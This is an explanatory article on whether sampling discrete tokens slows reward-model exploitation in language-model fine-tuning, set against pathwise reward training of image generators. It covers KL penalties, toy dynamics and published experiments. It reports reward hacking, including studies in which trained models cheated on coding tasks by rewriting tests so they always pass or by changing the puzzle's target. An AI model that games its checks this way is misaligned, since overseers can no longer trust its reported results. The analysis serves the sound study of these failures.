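# Whether discrete token sampling slows reward-model exploitation in language model fine-tuning

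## The claim, and how reward fine-tuning works

Reward fine-tuning trains a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts what people prefer. Fine-tuning can raise the score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, without making the answers any better. One argument is that language models are partly protected from this because they generate text by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Derivatives can't pass through the sampling step, so the training algorithm gets an answer's score but not its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the answer would raise the score fastest. The scored answers are also the language model's own samples, which look like ordinary text. If this argument is right, language models should exploit their reward models more slowly than image generators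 trained directly on the reward model's gradient.

### From preference judgements to a score

The raw material is a set of comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit the reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the answer, and a lead of three points to 95 per cent. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 4 means little except next to another reward from the same model. The comparisons cover a tiny share of all possible strings, mostly strings that some earlier language model wrote. Everywhere else the reward model extrapolates.

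Researchers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for anything that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are tokens, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the standard setup, in which a true reward exists but nobody can compute it, so the policy trains on a proxy. The proxy reward is the reward model's score. The gold reward is an independent measure of quality that the experimenter trusts more, such as new human ratings or, in laboratory studies, a larger reward model that stands in for the humans.

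Exploitation, which most papers call "reward hacking" or "overoptimization", means that the proxy reward rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model may predict the observed preference judgements well and still offer no guarantee once it becomes the target of optimization. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant. A language model that samples its tokens is a stochastic policy, so sampling cannot make a proxy unhackable in this sense. It might still change how far a training run gets before exploitation starts.

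### How a policy learns from the score

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that works from scores alone. The policy draws an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes that answer more likely if the score is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) clips the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set ratio within one round of updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws several answers to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. All three rely on the score-function gradient, which uses the reward model's numerical output but not its internals.

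Image generators allow another approach. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, and the finished image is a differentiable function of the model's parameters. An algorithm can therefore differentiate the reward model with respect to the image and carry that derivative back into the generator, which gives the pathwise gradient. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls this method direct reward backpropagation and compares it with PPO. According to the paper, it trains much faster than PPO but uses more memory and requires a differentiable reward.

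Best-of-n draws n answers from a model without training it and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This makes it a useful control, because any answer that exploits the reward model came from the original model.

Developers often add a charge for straying from the starting point. The policy then maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀), with KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π is the tuned policy, π₀ the initial one, and the sum runs over outputs y. The KL divergence comes in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and β sets the price per nat. As Uehara and colleagues show, the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

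π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

An output that the initial model makes 100 nats less probable than a rival needs a reward advantage of 100β to make up the difference. At β = 0.1 that is ten points, and a three-point advantage already means near-certain preference. A long string of gibberish can start many hundreds of nats behind, while a fluent answer with some padding may start only a few nats behind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that recent training recipes sometimes omit the penalty, and cites those for the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo.

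### Two arguments that can come apart

The claim contains two arguments, and it helps to give them names.

**Part A** concerns how much information the policy gets from the reward model. Sampling a token blocks the reward model's input gradient from reaching the policy, so the policy gets one number per answer instead of the slope for every output coordinate that a pathwise method would provide.

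**Part B** of the claim is that sampled text stays near ordinary text, where the reward model is more accurate. Ordinary text here means text to which the initial model gives non-negligible probability.

Part A can hold while Part B fails. A policy that learns from bare scores can still drift, over enough updates, into text that the initial model would almost never have written. The reverse is also possible, because a pathwise method can use a KL penalty to stay close to the initial model. Uehara and colleagues include the same penalty in their pseudocode for PPO and for reward backpropagation, and they classify both methods as "non-distribution-constrained" because both still work with the penalty set to zero. Staying close to the initial model therefore depends on small updates, a short run or an explicit penalty, and not on sampling alone.

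Both parts also apply mainly to nonsense exploits, which raise the score with text that no reader would accept. They apply less to readable exploits, which gain unearned score in fluent text through length or flattery. For example, some samples are longer than others by chance, and if the longer ones score higher, a score-function update will reinforce length without any input gradient. So even if Part A and Part B are both true, discrete sampling could protect against only a narrow range of exploits.

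### Why the missing gradient might matter

An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 786,432 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the score has a slope of 0.0001 with respect to each number, positive for some and negative for others. Changing every number by 0.01 would hardly alter the image to a person. If the direction of each change is random, the effects nearly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.0009. If each number instead moves in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up to about 0.79.

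Preference data determine the reward model's slopes only along directions in which the training examples differ. In the remaining directions the slopes are arbitrary, which is harmless until the input moves along them. Gradient ascent on the input does so immediately, because there are so many such directions and each contributes a little. The same effect appears in adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that fool a network. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) traces both adversarial behaviour and reward hacking to sharp regions of the reward landscape, and proposes training on gradients from a flattened version of it. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports this failure in an image generator trained with ReFL, a method that backpropagates the gradient of a reward model called ImageReward. The score rose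 quickly, but the generator ended up producing over-detailed images with high-frequency noise.

The direct version of this does not work on text. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, names two obstacles to building adversarial examples out of words: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and the search would need gradients with respect to a discrete input. However, a reward model first converts tokens into vectors, and its score has a gradient with respect to those vectors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used a search method based on such gradients to look for token strings with high reward. An outside attacker can therefore use the gradient, and sampling only keeps it from reaching the policy during ordinary training.

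### Who has argued which part

Part A appears mostly in work on images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, credit *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* with the hypothesis that gradient-based methods are more susceptible to reward hacking because they access the reward gradient directly. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) similarly states that first-order optimization is generally more efficient but "carries a higher risk of reward hacking". The first is a hypothesis and the second is a sentence in a survey of related work, so neither is strong evidence. Hong and colleagues also trained image models by reinforcement learning and found distorted objects and duplicated limbs under every reward they tried.

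*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes a more general argument related to Part A. It argues that a system's ability to exploit the network that supervises it depends partly on its access to that network, which can range from a rough idea of the evaluation, to being able to submit queries, to having the weights. A policy that trains on scores effectively has query access. In a table that its authors call subjective, the essay rates a system trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward "Medium" for its ability to exploit the reward model and "High" for both its incentive to do so and the overall risk.

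Kwa and colleagues state Part B most clearly. They say the KL penalty mainly serves to keep the policy within a distribution similar to the one it trained on, where the reward model's errors are ideally small enough for its corrections to help. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build the same idea into a definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and reward hacking as what happens when optimization breaks that correlation. They also argue that regularization towards the base policy can prevent reward hacking.

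Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, then some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, yet do no better than it on true quality. These policies produce an extremely overrated output a tiny fraction of the time. The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so the proof probably does not apply to those models. But it does show that a small KL divergence guarantees little by itself, and that Part B needs an assumption about how the errors are distributed.

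None of these works joins the two parts into one argument about text. The claim combines image researchers' worry about gradients with a point about staying close to the base model, made by theorists of language-model training. Not everyone regards the missing gradient as an advantage. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT, a pathwise method for image generators, and observed that where a reward is differentiable, "using reinforcement learning discards useful information". They saw reward hacking in their own runs and concluded that finding the gaps in a reward efficiently is a step towards fixing them, which makes fast exploitation useful to a developer who intends to repair the reward model.

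### What "slows" could mean

The speed of reward-model exploitation could be measured in at least four ways: per training step (one update to the policy), per reward query (one output scored by the reward model), per unit of KL divergence (how far the policy has moved from its starting point), or as the gold reward lost per unit of proxy reward gained.

Counting training steps does not distinguish slow exploitation from slow learning. Suppose two runs train against the same reward model, and both push the proxy reward two points past where the gold reward peaked. One takes 500 updates and the other 50,000, and the gold reward falls by 0.4 in both. Measured in steps, exploitation was a hundred times slower in the longer run, but both runs lost 0.2 of gold reward per point of proxy reward. Lowering the learning rate could produce the same delay. Counting reward queries has the same problem.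 Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning baseline, but this does not show which method gives up more real quality for a given score.

KL divergence is a better measure of progress because it tracks how far the policy has moved, regardless of how much training that took. But it can also increase through changes of wording that affect neither reward. Only comparing the gold reward with the proxy reward can distinguish slower exploitation from slower learning. On a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, token sampling would count as preventing exploitation if the curve never turned down in the range tested, and as delaying it if the curve turned down at a higher proxy score. If the curve stayed the same and the policy only moved along it more slowly, exploitation would have slowed no more than learning in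 general.

The ratio requires a gold measurement, and many experiments have little or no gold data. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, for example, acknowledges that its evaluation relies mainly on proxy metrics, with a limited human study. Comparing the ratio across different reward models is also not very informative, because a point on one model's scale may not equal a point on another's.

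### A grid for comparing the cases

The handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) sorts reward fine-tuning methods by whether they use the reward model's gradient. Dividing them again by type of output gives four groups. The grid below lists the methods in each group but not their results.

| | Score-function gradient | Pathwise gradient |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete outputs** | PPO or GRPO on a language model | A language model trained through relaxed tokens |
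| **Continuous outputs** | PPO on an image generator | ReFL or DRaFT on an image generator |

A relaxed token replaces one sampled token with a weighted mixture of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside a network), so that a gradient can pass through. Comparing cells along a row tests Part A, because the type of output stays fixed while the availability of the gradient changes. If text is protected from reward-model exploitation because the gradient is missing, relaxed tokens should lose more gold reward per point of proxy reward than PPO does on the same language model, and ReFL should lose more than PPO on the same image generator. Comparing cells down a column tests whether discreteness has any effect beyond removing the gradient. Best-of-n updates no parameters, but it also uses only scores, so it belongs beside the top left cell as a control. Part B has no axis in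 the table. The strength of the KL penalty and the distance from the initial model can vary in any cell, and a comparison that doesn't control for them may attribute to the gradient an effect that came from staying close to the initial model.

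## What a policy learns from scores without the gradient

If an image generator adds random noise to its output, training it on scores alone makes its updates less precise than training it with the scorer's gradient, but the updates point in the same direction on average. The comparison is less direct for a language model, because its tokens must be changed before a pathwise gradient can pass through them.

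### Two estimates of the same slope

Training aims to raise the expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and the sum runs over all possible answers. Only π depends on θ, and ∇π equals π ∇ log π, so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)]

The last expression, the score-function gradient, is an average over the policy's own samples. An algorithm can therefore estimate it by sampling answers, multiplying each answer's ∇ log π(y) by its score, and averaging the results. Subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the expected value, because probabilities sum to 1, which makes the expected value of ∇ log π(y) zero.

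The pathwise gradient needs an output that moves smoothly when the parameters move. Take a Gaussian policy, which outputs y = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. There are two ways to write the slope of the expected reward with respect to μ:

- pathwise: E[r′(μ + σε)]
- score-function: E[r(μ + σε) · ε/σ]

Integration by parts turns one into the other, as long as r is smooth and doesn't grow too fast. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) surveys both as ways to estimate the gradient of an expectation with respect to the parameters of a distribution.

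Using scores without the gradient makes the policy's updates noisier. Suppose the reward is linear in d output coordinates, with slope g, and σ is the same in each coordinate. The pathwise method recovers g exactly from one sample, while the score-function method, with the mean score as its baseline, gives g plus noise whose expected squared length is d + 1 times the squared length of g. For an image of 786,432 numbers, an algorithm would have to average about 786,000 scored images to reduce the noise to the size of g. Real generators need fewer because each parameter affects many pixels.

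But the noise in the estimate is spread almost evenly across directions. In any single direction, its variance is between one and two times the squared length of g, whether that direction leads to a better picture or to an adversarial texture. If the two slopes are equally steep, the noise obscures them about equally. So for a continuous policy, Part A predicts slower learning in general, and an extra delay for exploits only where their slopes are shallower.

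Scores could help more than that because a score-function method needs output noise, which averages the reward over a neighbourhood of each output. If a reward surface has ripples 0.01 high with slopes of up to 10, noise much wider than a ripple makes the ripples cancel on average for both estimators. But a pathwise method can also train with little or no noise, and then it follows each ripple. The protection here comes from the smoothing, which a developer could also add to a pathwise method.

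In language models, the length of an answer adds noise to the gradient estimate. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and a single score multiplies every term, so the policy receives only one number for the 500 choices in a 500-token answer. Nel (2026) notes in *GRADE* that the variance of the estimate grows with the length of the answer and the entropy of the policy, but that the estimate is unbiased.

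### Relaxed tokens climb a different objective

Giving the reward model a mixture of embeddings lets a pathwise gradient through, but it also changes what the policy is maximizing.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings at −1 and +1 on a line. The reward model scores them 0 and 0.2, but between them its score rises to a peak of 3 at the point 0.3. No text has an embedding there, so the preference data did not rule out the peak.

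Let w be the policy's probability of choosing the token at +1. A policy that samples real tokens has an expected score of 0.2w, so following the score-function gradient always increases w, moving the policy towards w = 1 and a score of 0.2. The relaxed policy instead feeds the reward model a mixture of the two tokens, at the point 2w − 1. It settles at w = 0.65, where the mixture is at 0.3 and scores 3. When this policy samples tokens again, its average score is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13.

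The two gradients can point in opposite directions. At w = 0.9, sampled tokens score 0.18 on average. Relaxed training then lowers w to 0.65, away from the better token, while the mixture's score rises to 3. Comparisons of the two methods should therefore measure the proxy reward on sampled text, since a mixture's score may belong to an output that the policy can never produce. The objectives differ only because the reward model is not linear between the two tokens.

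Two common techniques bring the mixtures closer to text. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the policy's logits (the raw numbers from which it computes token probabilities), divides them by a temperature, and converts the results into weights. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and that token follows the same distribution as an ordinary sample. Nel states that the gradient is a biased estimate of the discrete objective's gradient, and that lowering the temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance. The straight-through estimator gives the reward model only the token with the most weight in the forward pass, but differentiates in the backward pass as though the input had been the soft weights.

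Scoring only real tokens does not stop the reward curve between them from influencing the policy. Suppose the curve in the toy example has a slope of +2 at −1 and −4 at +1. Each sample of −1 then pushes w up, and each sample of +1 pushes it down twice as hard. The slopes at the real tokens therefore lead the policy towards the peak between them, even though no mixture is ever scored. In a simple straight-through version without Gumbel noise, the pushes balance at w = 1/3, where the policy picks the worse token two-thirds of the time and its average reward is about 0.07.

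### How rarity delays an exploit

Let a single logit z set the probability p that the policy produces an exploit, and let every other answer score Δ points less. The expected reward is Δp plus a constant, and its slope with respect to z is Δp(1 − p). If training follows that slope exactly, with no sampling noise, then z rises at the rate Δp(1 − p). A change in z moves p by another factor of p(1 − p), so

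dp/dt = Δ p²(1 − p)²

Integrating gives the time in which the exploit grows from an initial probability p₀ to half of all answers:

t = (1/Δ) · [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

When p₀ is small, the first term dominates and the wait is roughly 1/(Δp₀). The times below are illustrative and use Δ = 1, and one unit of time is one training step at a learning rate of 1.

| Initial probability | Time to reach 50% |
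|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 108 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,000,027 |

The rarest exploit stays below 1 per cent for 99.99 per cent of its wait, then makes the rest of its rise in the last 108 units. A developer who checks a few dozen answers now and then would have little warning.

Little of this delay comes from the missing input gradient. A relaxed policy's gradient also passes through the softmax function, which introduces the same factor of w(1 − w). If the reward is linear between the two tokens, the relaxed policy follows the same equation as the one above. Under exact gradient flow, the 1/p₀ wait results from starting with a low probability, so it supports Part B.

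A score-function update contains no information about an exploit that the policy hasn't drawn, whereas the relaxed gradient pulls slightly towards every token at every step. Learning an exploit from scores therefore depends partly on chance. Best-of-n isolates this effect. If each draw has probability p₀ of including the exploit, the chance that n draws include it is 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For p₀ = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.1 per cent at n = 1,000 and 5.8 per cent at n = 60,000, and it reaches 50 per cent at about 693,000 draws. Sixty thousand is a realistic number of draws for a small training run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected more than 19.3 million answers over 325 runs, or about 59,000 per run. Most runs of that size would never draw a one-in-a-million exploit unless training first made it more likely.

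When the algorithm rescales rewards, the size of the reward advantage matters less than the formula implies. GRPO usually subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one exploit appears among G answers that otherwise tie, its rescaled advantage is √(G − 1), whether it beats the others by 0.1 points or by 5. This is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. For a rare exploit, moving from 16 to 64 answers would halve the wait measured in training steps but double it measured in reward queries. Deng and colleagues found that more answers per prompt can make exploitation start earlier, which they attribute to the better chance of discovering a rare exploit.

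### Competition, shared parameters and small steps

With more than two kinds of answer, competition from another answer can delay learning of the exploit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started at 5 per cent and the second best at 1 per cent, training came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When those two starting values were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. Competition made the delay much longer than 1/p₀ scaling would predict, since a fivefold difference in starting probability would give only a fivefold difference in delay. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a multi-step problem in which the best action's logit keeps falling during an initial stage.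 If the best action is an exploit and the second best is an honest improvement, the policy learns the honest behaviour first.

Language models don't have a separate logit for every answer, however. Their parameters are shared, and rewarding one answer changes the probability of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the consequences for training in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. They call a wrong answer that passes the check a hack. If a is the share of answers that pass and q is the share of those that are hacks, then under exact gradient flow the log-odds of q change at the rate

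a(1 − a) · [L + qD]

D measures how differently the parameters affect hacks and correct answers, and it is never negative. Hacks add more to the gradient as they become more common, so qD creates a feedback loop. L, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers.

If correct answers, hacks and rejected answers each had one logit of their own, L would be −1 and D would be 2. The rate would then be a(1 − a)(2q − 1), so a hack that earns no more than a correct answer would lose share whenever it started below half. With positive leakage, a rare hack gains share instead, because the qD term is negligible and L doesn't shrink with q. If the leakage rate stayed constant, the log-odds would rise steadily and the wait would grow with ln(1/q₀) instead of 1/q₀. For a hack with a one-in-a-million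 share, that factor would be about 14 instead of a million. Padding might spread this way, if training that rewards thorough answers also makes the policy more long-winded.

A policy can also reach a rare exploit easily if it can learn it in stages. Suppose six tokens each have an independent 10 per cent chance of appearing, so all six appear together in one in a million answers. If the reward model gives a reward of Δ only for the complete set, exact gradient flow takes about 216,000/Δ units of time to raise each token's probability to 50 per cent. If it gives Δ/6 for each token separately, this takes about 80/Δ. These numbers are again illustrative, but reward models give graded scores, which can lead a policy to strings that it would almost never have sampled at the start.

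### What training runs show about initial frequency

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of initial frequency directly. Models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by completing one code file, and a second file contained the test. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing it, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. The reward came from a program, not a learned reward model, but the policies sampled tokens and trained with GRPO on scores alone.

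Two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Their cheating rate was still near zero when reinforcement learning began, but during training it peaked at 80 to 90 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

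How a model cheats also appears to depend on what it has already seen. After seeing the examples, Qwen2.5-7B cheated by overriding the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the puzzle's target number to match an expression it could compute.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples each time, with cheating in 5, 10 or 20 per cent of them. Cheating came earlier with larger shares in all three models they tested. For Llama-3.2-3B, every share led to a cheating rate near 80 per cent, so a low starting frequency only delayed the outcome. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 5 per cent share led to a cheating rate that levelled off at about 19 per cent, well below the rates for the other two shares. The one-logit equation can't produce such a plateau, because its exploit always takes over eventually.

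The initial frequency of reward hacking isn't enough to predict when it will become common. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues for treating reward hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. Deng and colleagues agree that the starting rate is informative, but in their coding tasks a policy with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were reward hacks. Prompt order and learning rate also affected how long this took.

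The researchers also built a simulator of these dynamics and used it to choose four prompt orders. In real training, cheating became dominant 96.6 per cent later on average under these orders than under four baseline orders, and the rate of correct answers without cheating was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. So prompt order can postpone exploitation without sacrificing learning. But the researchers measured accuracy before cheating became dominant, so the runs in which this happened later had more time to improve. All the runs used GRPO, so access to a gradient does not explain the differences between them.

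### What remains at convergence

Rarity can only buy time, unless something changes the point at which training ends. With a KL penalty, that point is the optimal policy π* from the previous section, which weights each answer's initial probability by exp(r(y)/β). If Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, then

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore unique and does not depend on the gradient estimator. Pathwise and score-function methods applied to the same continuous output have the same optimum. Relaxed tokens are an exception to the extent that they replace r with a score for mixtures of tokens.

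The table gives the final share of each of two invented exploits in an otherwise uniform population of answers. The rare one starts at one in a million and has a reward advantage of 5. The common one starts at 20 per cent and has an advantage of 1.

| KL price β | Rare exploit, final share | Common exploit, final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 65% |
| 0.2 | over 99.99% | 97% |

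The rare exploit goes from negligible to dominant over a small range of β, and makes up half of all answers at about β = 0.36. A strong enough penalty prevents the exploit from taking over, however long training lasts, but no estimator can do this. This calculation assumes a fixed advantage of 5, but the rarest outputs may have much larger advantages if reward errors are heavy-tailed.

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved a result that applies before full convergence. If a method stays within the same KL budget as the optimal policy and its expected reward is within ε of the optimal policy's, its output distribution must be within ε/β nats of the optimal one. With β = 0.2 and a reward shortfall of 0.01 points, that is 0.05 nats, so the two policies' probabilities of any given exploit differ by at most 16 percentage points. Methods that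 score nearly as well as possible for their KL divergence therefore can't differ much in what they exploit.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest reward available at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after an extensive search over settings. The limit is therefore a poor predictor of where a given PPO run will stop. Falling short of it doesn't make PPO safer, since the policy's KL divergence may come from changes that improve neither the proxy reward nor the true one.

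Their estimated limit can also miss rare exploits. It used 10,000 samples per prompt from the initial model, which have a 1 per cent chance of including a one-in-a-million answer. In the toy example, an answer that rare could make up nearly the whole optimal policy at β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators converge slowly when the penalty is small. A small penalty also makes errors in the reward matter more, because an error enters their formula for the lost gold reward through exp(error/β). An answer overrated by 2 points gets a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.2.

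A limit on training time can reduce exploitation more than the penalty does. In the one-logit model with β = 0.2, a rare exploit takes about 209,000 units of time to reach half of all answers, compared with 200,000 without a penalty. The optimum under the penalty consists almost entirely of the exploit, but a policy trained for only 50,000 units would still almost never produce it.

### Predictions for rare and common exploits

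Theory predicts that learning from scores alone delays exploits that the initial model almost never produces, unless a series of outputs with gradually rising scores, or updates to shared parameters, leads to them sooner. Most nonsense exploits should be of this kind, and many training runs should end before producing one.

The calculation predicts almost no delay for common exploits. An exploit that starts in 20 per cent of answers with a one-point advantage takes 6.5 units of time to reach half of answers, the same as an honest improvement with that starting share and advantage. Even before training, best-of-16 sampling would return that exploit 97 per cent of the time if it outscored everything else. Extra length and flattery probably start out this common, so a policy that samples its tokens should learn them about as fast as it learns anything else.

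## Image generators trained with and without the reward gradient

Researchers can train the same kind of image generator on the same kind of reward using either the pathwise gradient or reward scores alone. In their experiments, the pathwise gradient raises the reward much faster. But generators trained on scores alone also exploit their reward models, and with at least one popular reward model they develop much the same flaws.

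### How each method trains a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise that its developers have mixed into real images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise x_T and works backwards in steps. At step t the image is a mixture of picture and noise, with weights α_t and σ_t. The network ε_θ sees this mixture, the text prompt c and the step number, and its prediction of the noise gives an estimate of the clean picture:

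x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / α_t

The sampler combines this estimate with a smaller amount of noise to get x_{t−1}, then repeats until no noise is left. Stable Diffusion, the model used in many of these experiments, does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization) treats every denoising step as an action. Its sampler adds a little fresh random noise at each step, so each step has a probability that the algorithm can compute. The reward model scores the finished image, and the update makes all the steps that led to a high-scoring image more likely:

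∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

DDPO uses the score-function gradient with denoising steps in place of tokens, again with a single reward score for the whole sequence. Clark and colleagues describe it as essentially REINFORCE with some additions, such as clipping and reward normalization.

DRaFT can use a sampler that adds no randomness after the initial noise x_T. The finished image is then a fixed function of the parameters, the prompt and x_T, so the reward gradient can be backpropagated through the decoder and the denoising steps. The full version backpropagates through all 50 steps, and DRaFT-K through only the last K. DRaFT-LV uses only the last step but repeats it on freshly noised copies of the finished image, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy. ReFL stops denoising at a random late step, estimates the finished image x̂₀ directly from there, and scores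 that estimate. AlignProp also backpropagates through randomly chosen steps.

Backpropagating through more sampling steps doesn't necessarily help. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2), a reward model that other researchers had fitted to people's choices between pairs of images. After 10,000 training steps, full backpropagation reached a score of 0.3033, while backpropagation through the last sampling step alone reached 0.3467. They attribute the difference to gradients that explode over long chains. The one-step gradient was also nearly perpendicular to gradients backpropagated through more than 30 steps. The pathwise methods that work best in practice therefore follow a rough approximation of the true gradient.

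### The 200-fold speed difference

The best-known comparison of the two gradients dates from 2023, when Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The reward was the LAION aesthetic score, for which a small network on top of the image encoder CLIP rates a picture from 1 to 10 regardless of the prompt. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. DDPO's developers supplied this result because a bug had affected the aesthetic reward in their original paper. Clark and colleagues reported that DRaFT maximized the score more than 200 times faster. If that ratio applies to the number of reward queries needed to reach 7.4, DRaFT needed fewer than 250.

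The 200-fold figure measures the speed of optimization, not exploitation per unit of reward, and it depends on how efficient DDPO is. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several score-function methods for 300 iterations each, using the same number of images per iteration. On HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, DDPO raised the score from 0.1727 to 0.2752, while GRPO raised it to 0.3779, twice the gain. So part of DRaFT's advantage in 2023 may have come from weaknesses specific to DDPO rather than from weaknesses of score-function training in general.

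DRaFT's images improved at first, but the generator then collapsed to producing nearly identical high-reward images. Clark and colleagues tried two remedies. They applied dropout to the aesthetic network, switching off random parts of it during training, but the collapse continued even at a dropout rate of 95 per cent. They also added a bonus for differences between images, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

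In another experiment, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned the generator so that an image classifier would label its pictures as cats when the prompt asked for another animal, such as a mouse. The generator kept the mouse's shape but gave it a visibly cat-like texture. A pathwise method can change the image only through the generator's weights, which can't easily change each pixel independently. The earlier argument about tiny pixel changes, made for Part A, therefore probably overstates how quickly such a method finds invisible exploits.

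### Testing one reward model with another

A second reward model can give a rough independent measure of quality. Clark and colleagues trained some generators on HPSv2 and others on PickScore, which was itself trained on web app users' comparisons of generated pictures. They then scored the results with HPSv2.

| Generator | Trained on | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | – | 0.2695 |
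| ReFL | HPSv2 | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | HPSv2 | 0.3536 |
| DRaFT-LV | PickScore | 0.2870 |

Training on PickScore improved the images' HPSv2 score, even though HPSv2 was not used in that training. The gain was only about a fifth of that from training on HPSv2 directly, but the resulting score of 0.2870 is higher than that of any untuned generator Clark and colleagues list, including the larger SDXL, at 0.2773.

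The other four-fifths of the direct gain isn't necessarily exploitation, because the people who supplied the two sets of preferences may have had different tastes. There could also be more exploitation than the test detects, because both reward models started from the same network, OpenCLIP-H, and a mistake they share would look like real improvement. The test didn't include a DDPO run, so it can't show whether a score-function method would have transferred better.

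Clark and colleagues also compared ways to limit overfitting to the reward. Their method, DRaFT, trains with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small addition to it, BA. Multiplying BA by a number below 1 after training moves the generator partway back to its original weights. When they trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, this scaling worked better than stopping early or using a KL penalty. But their penalty covered only the last denoising step, so the result is weak evidence about how scaling compares with a penalty on the whole process.

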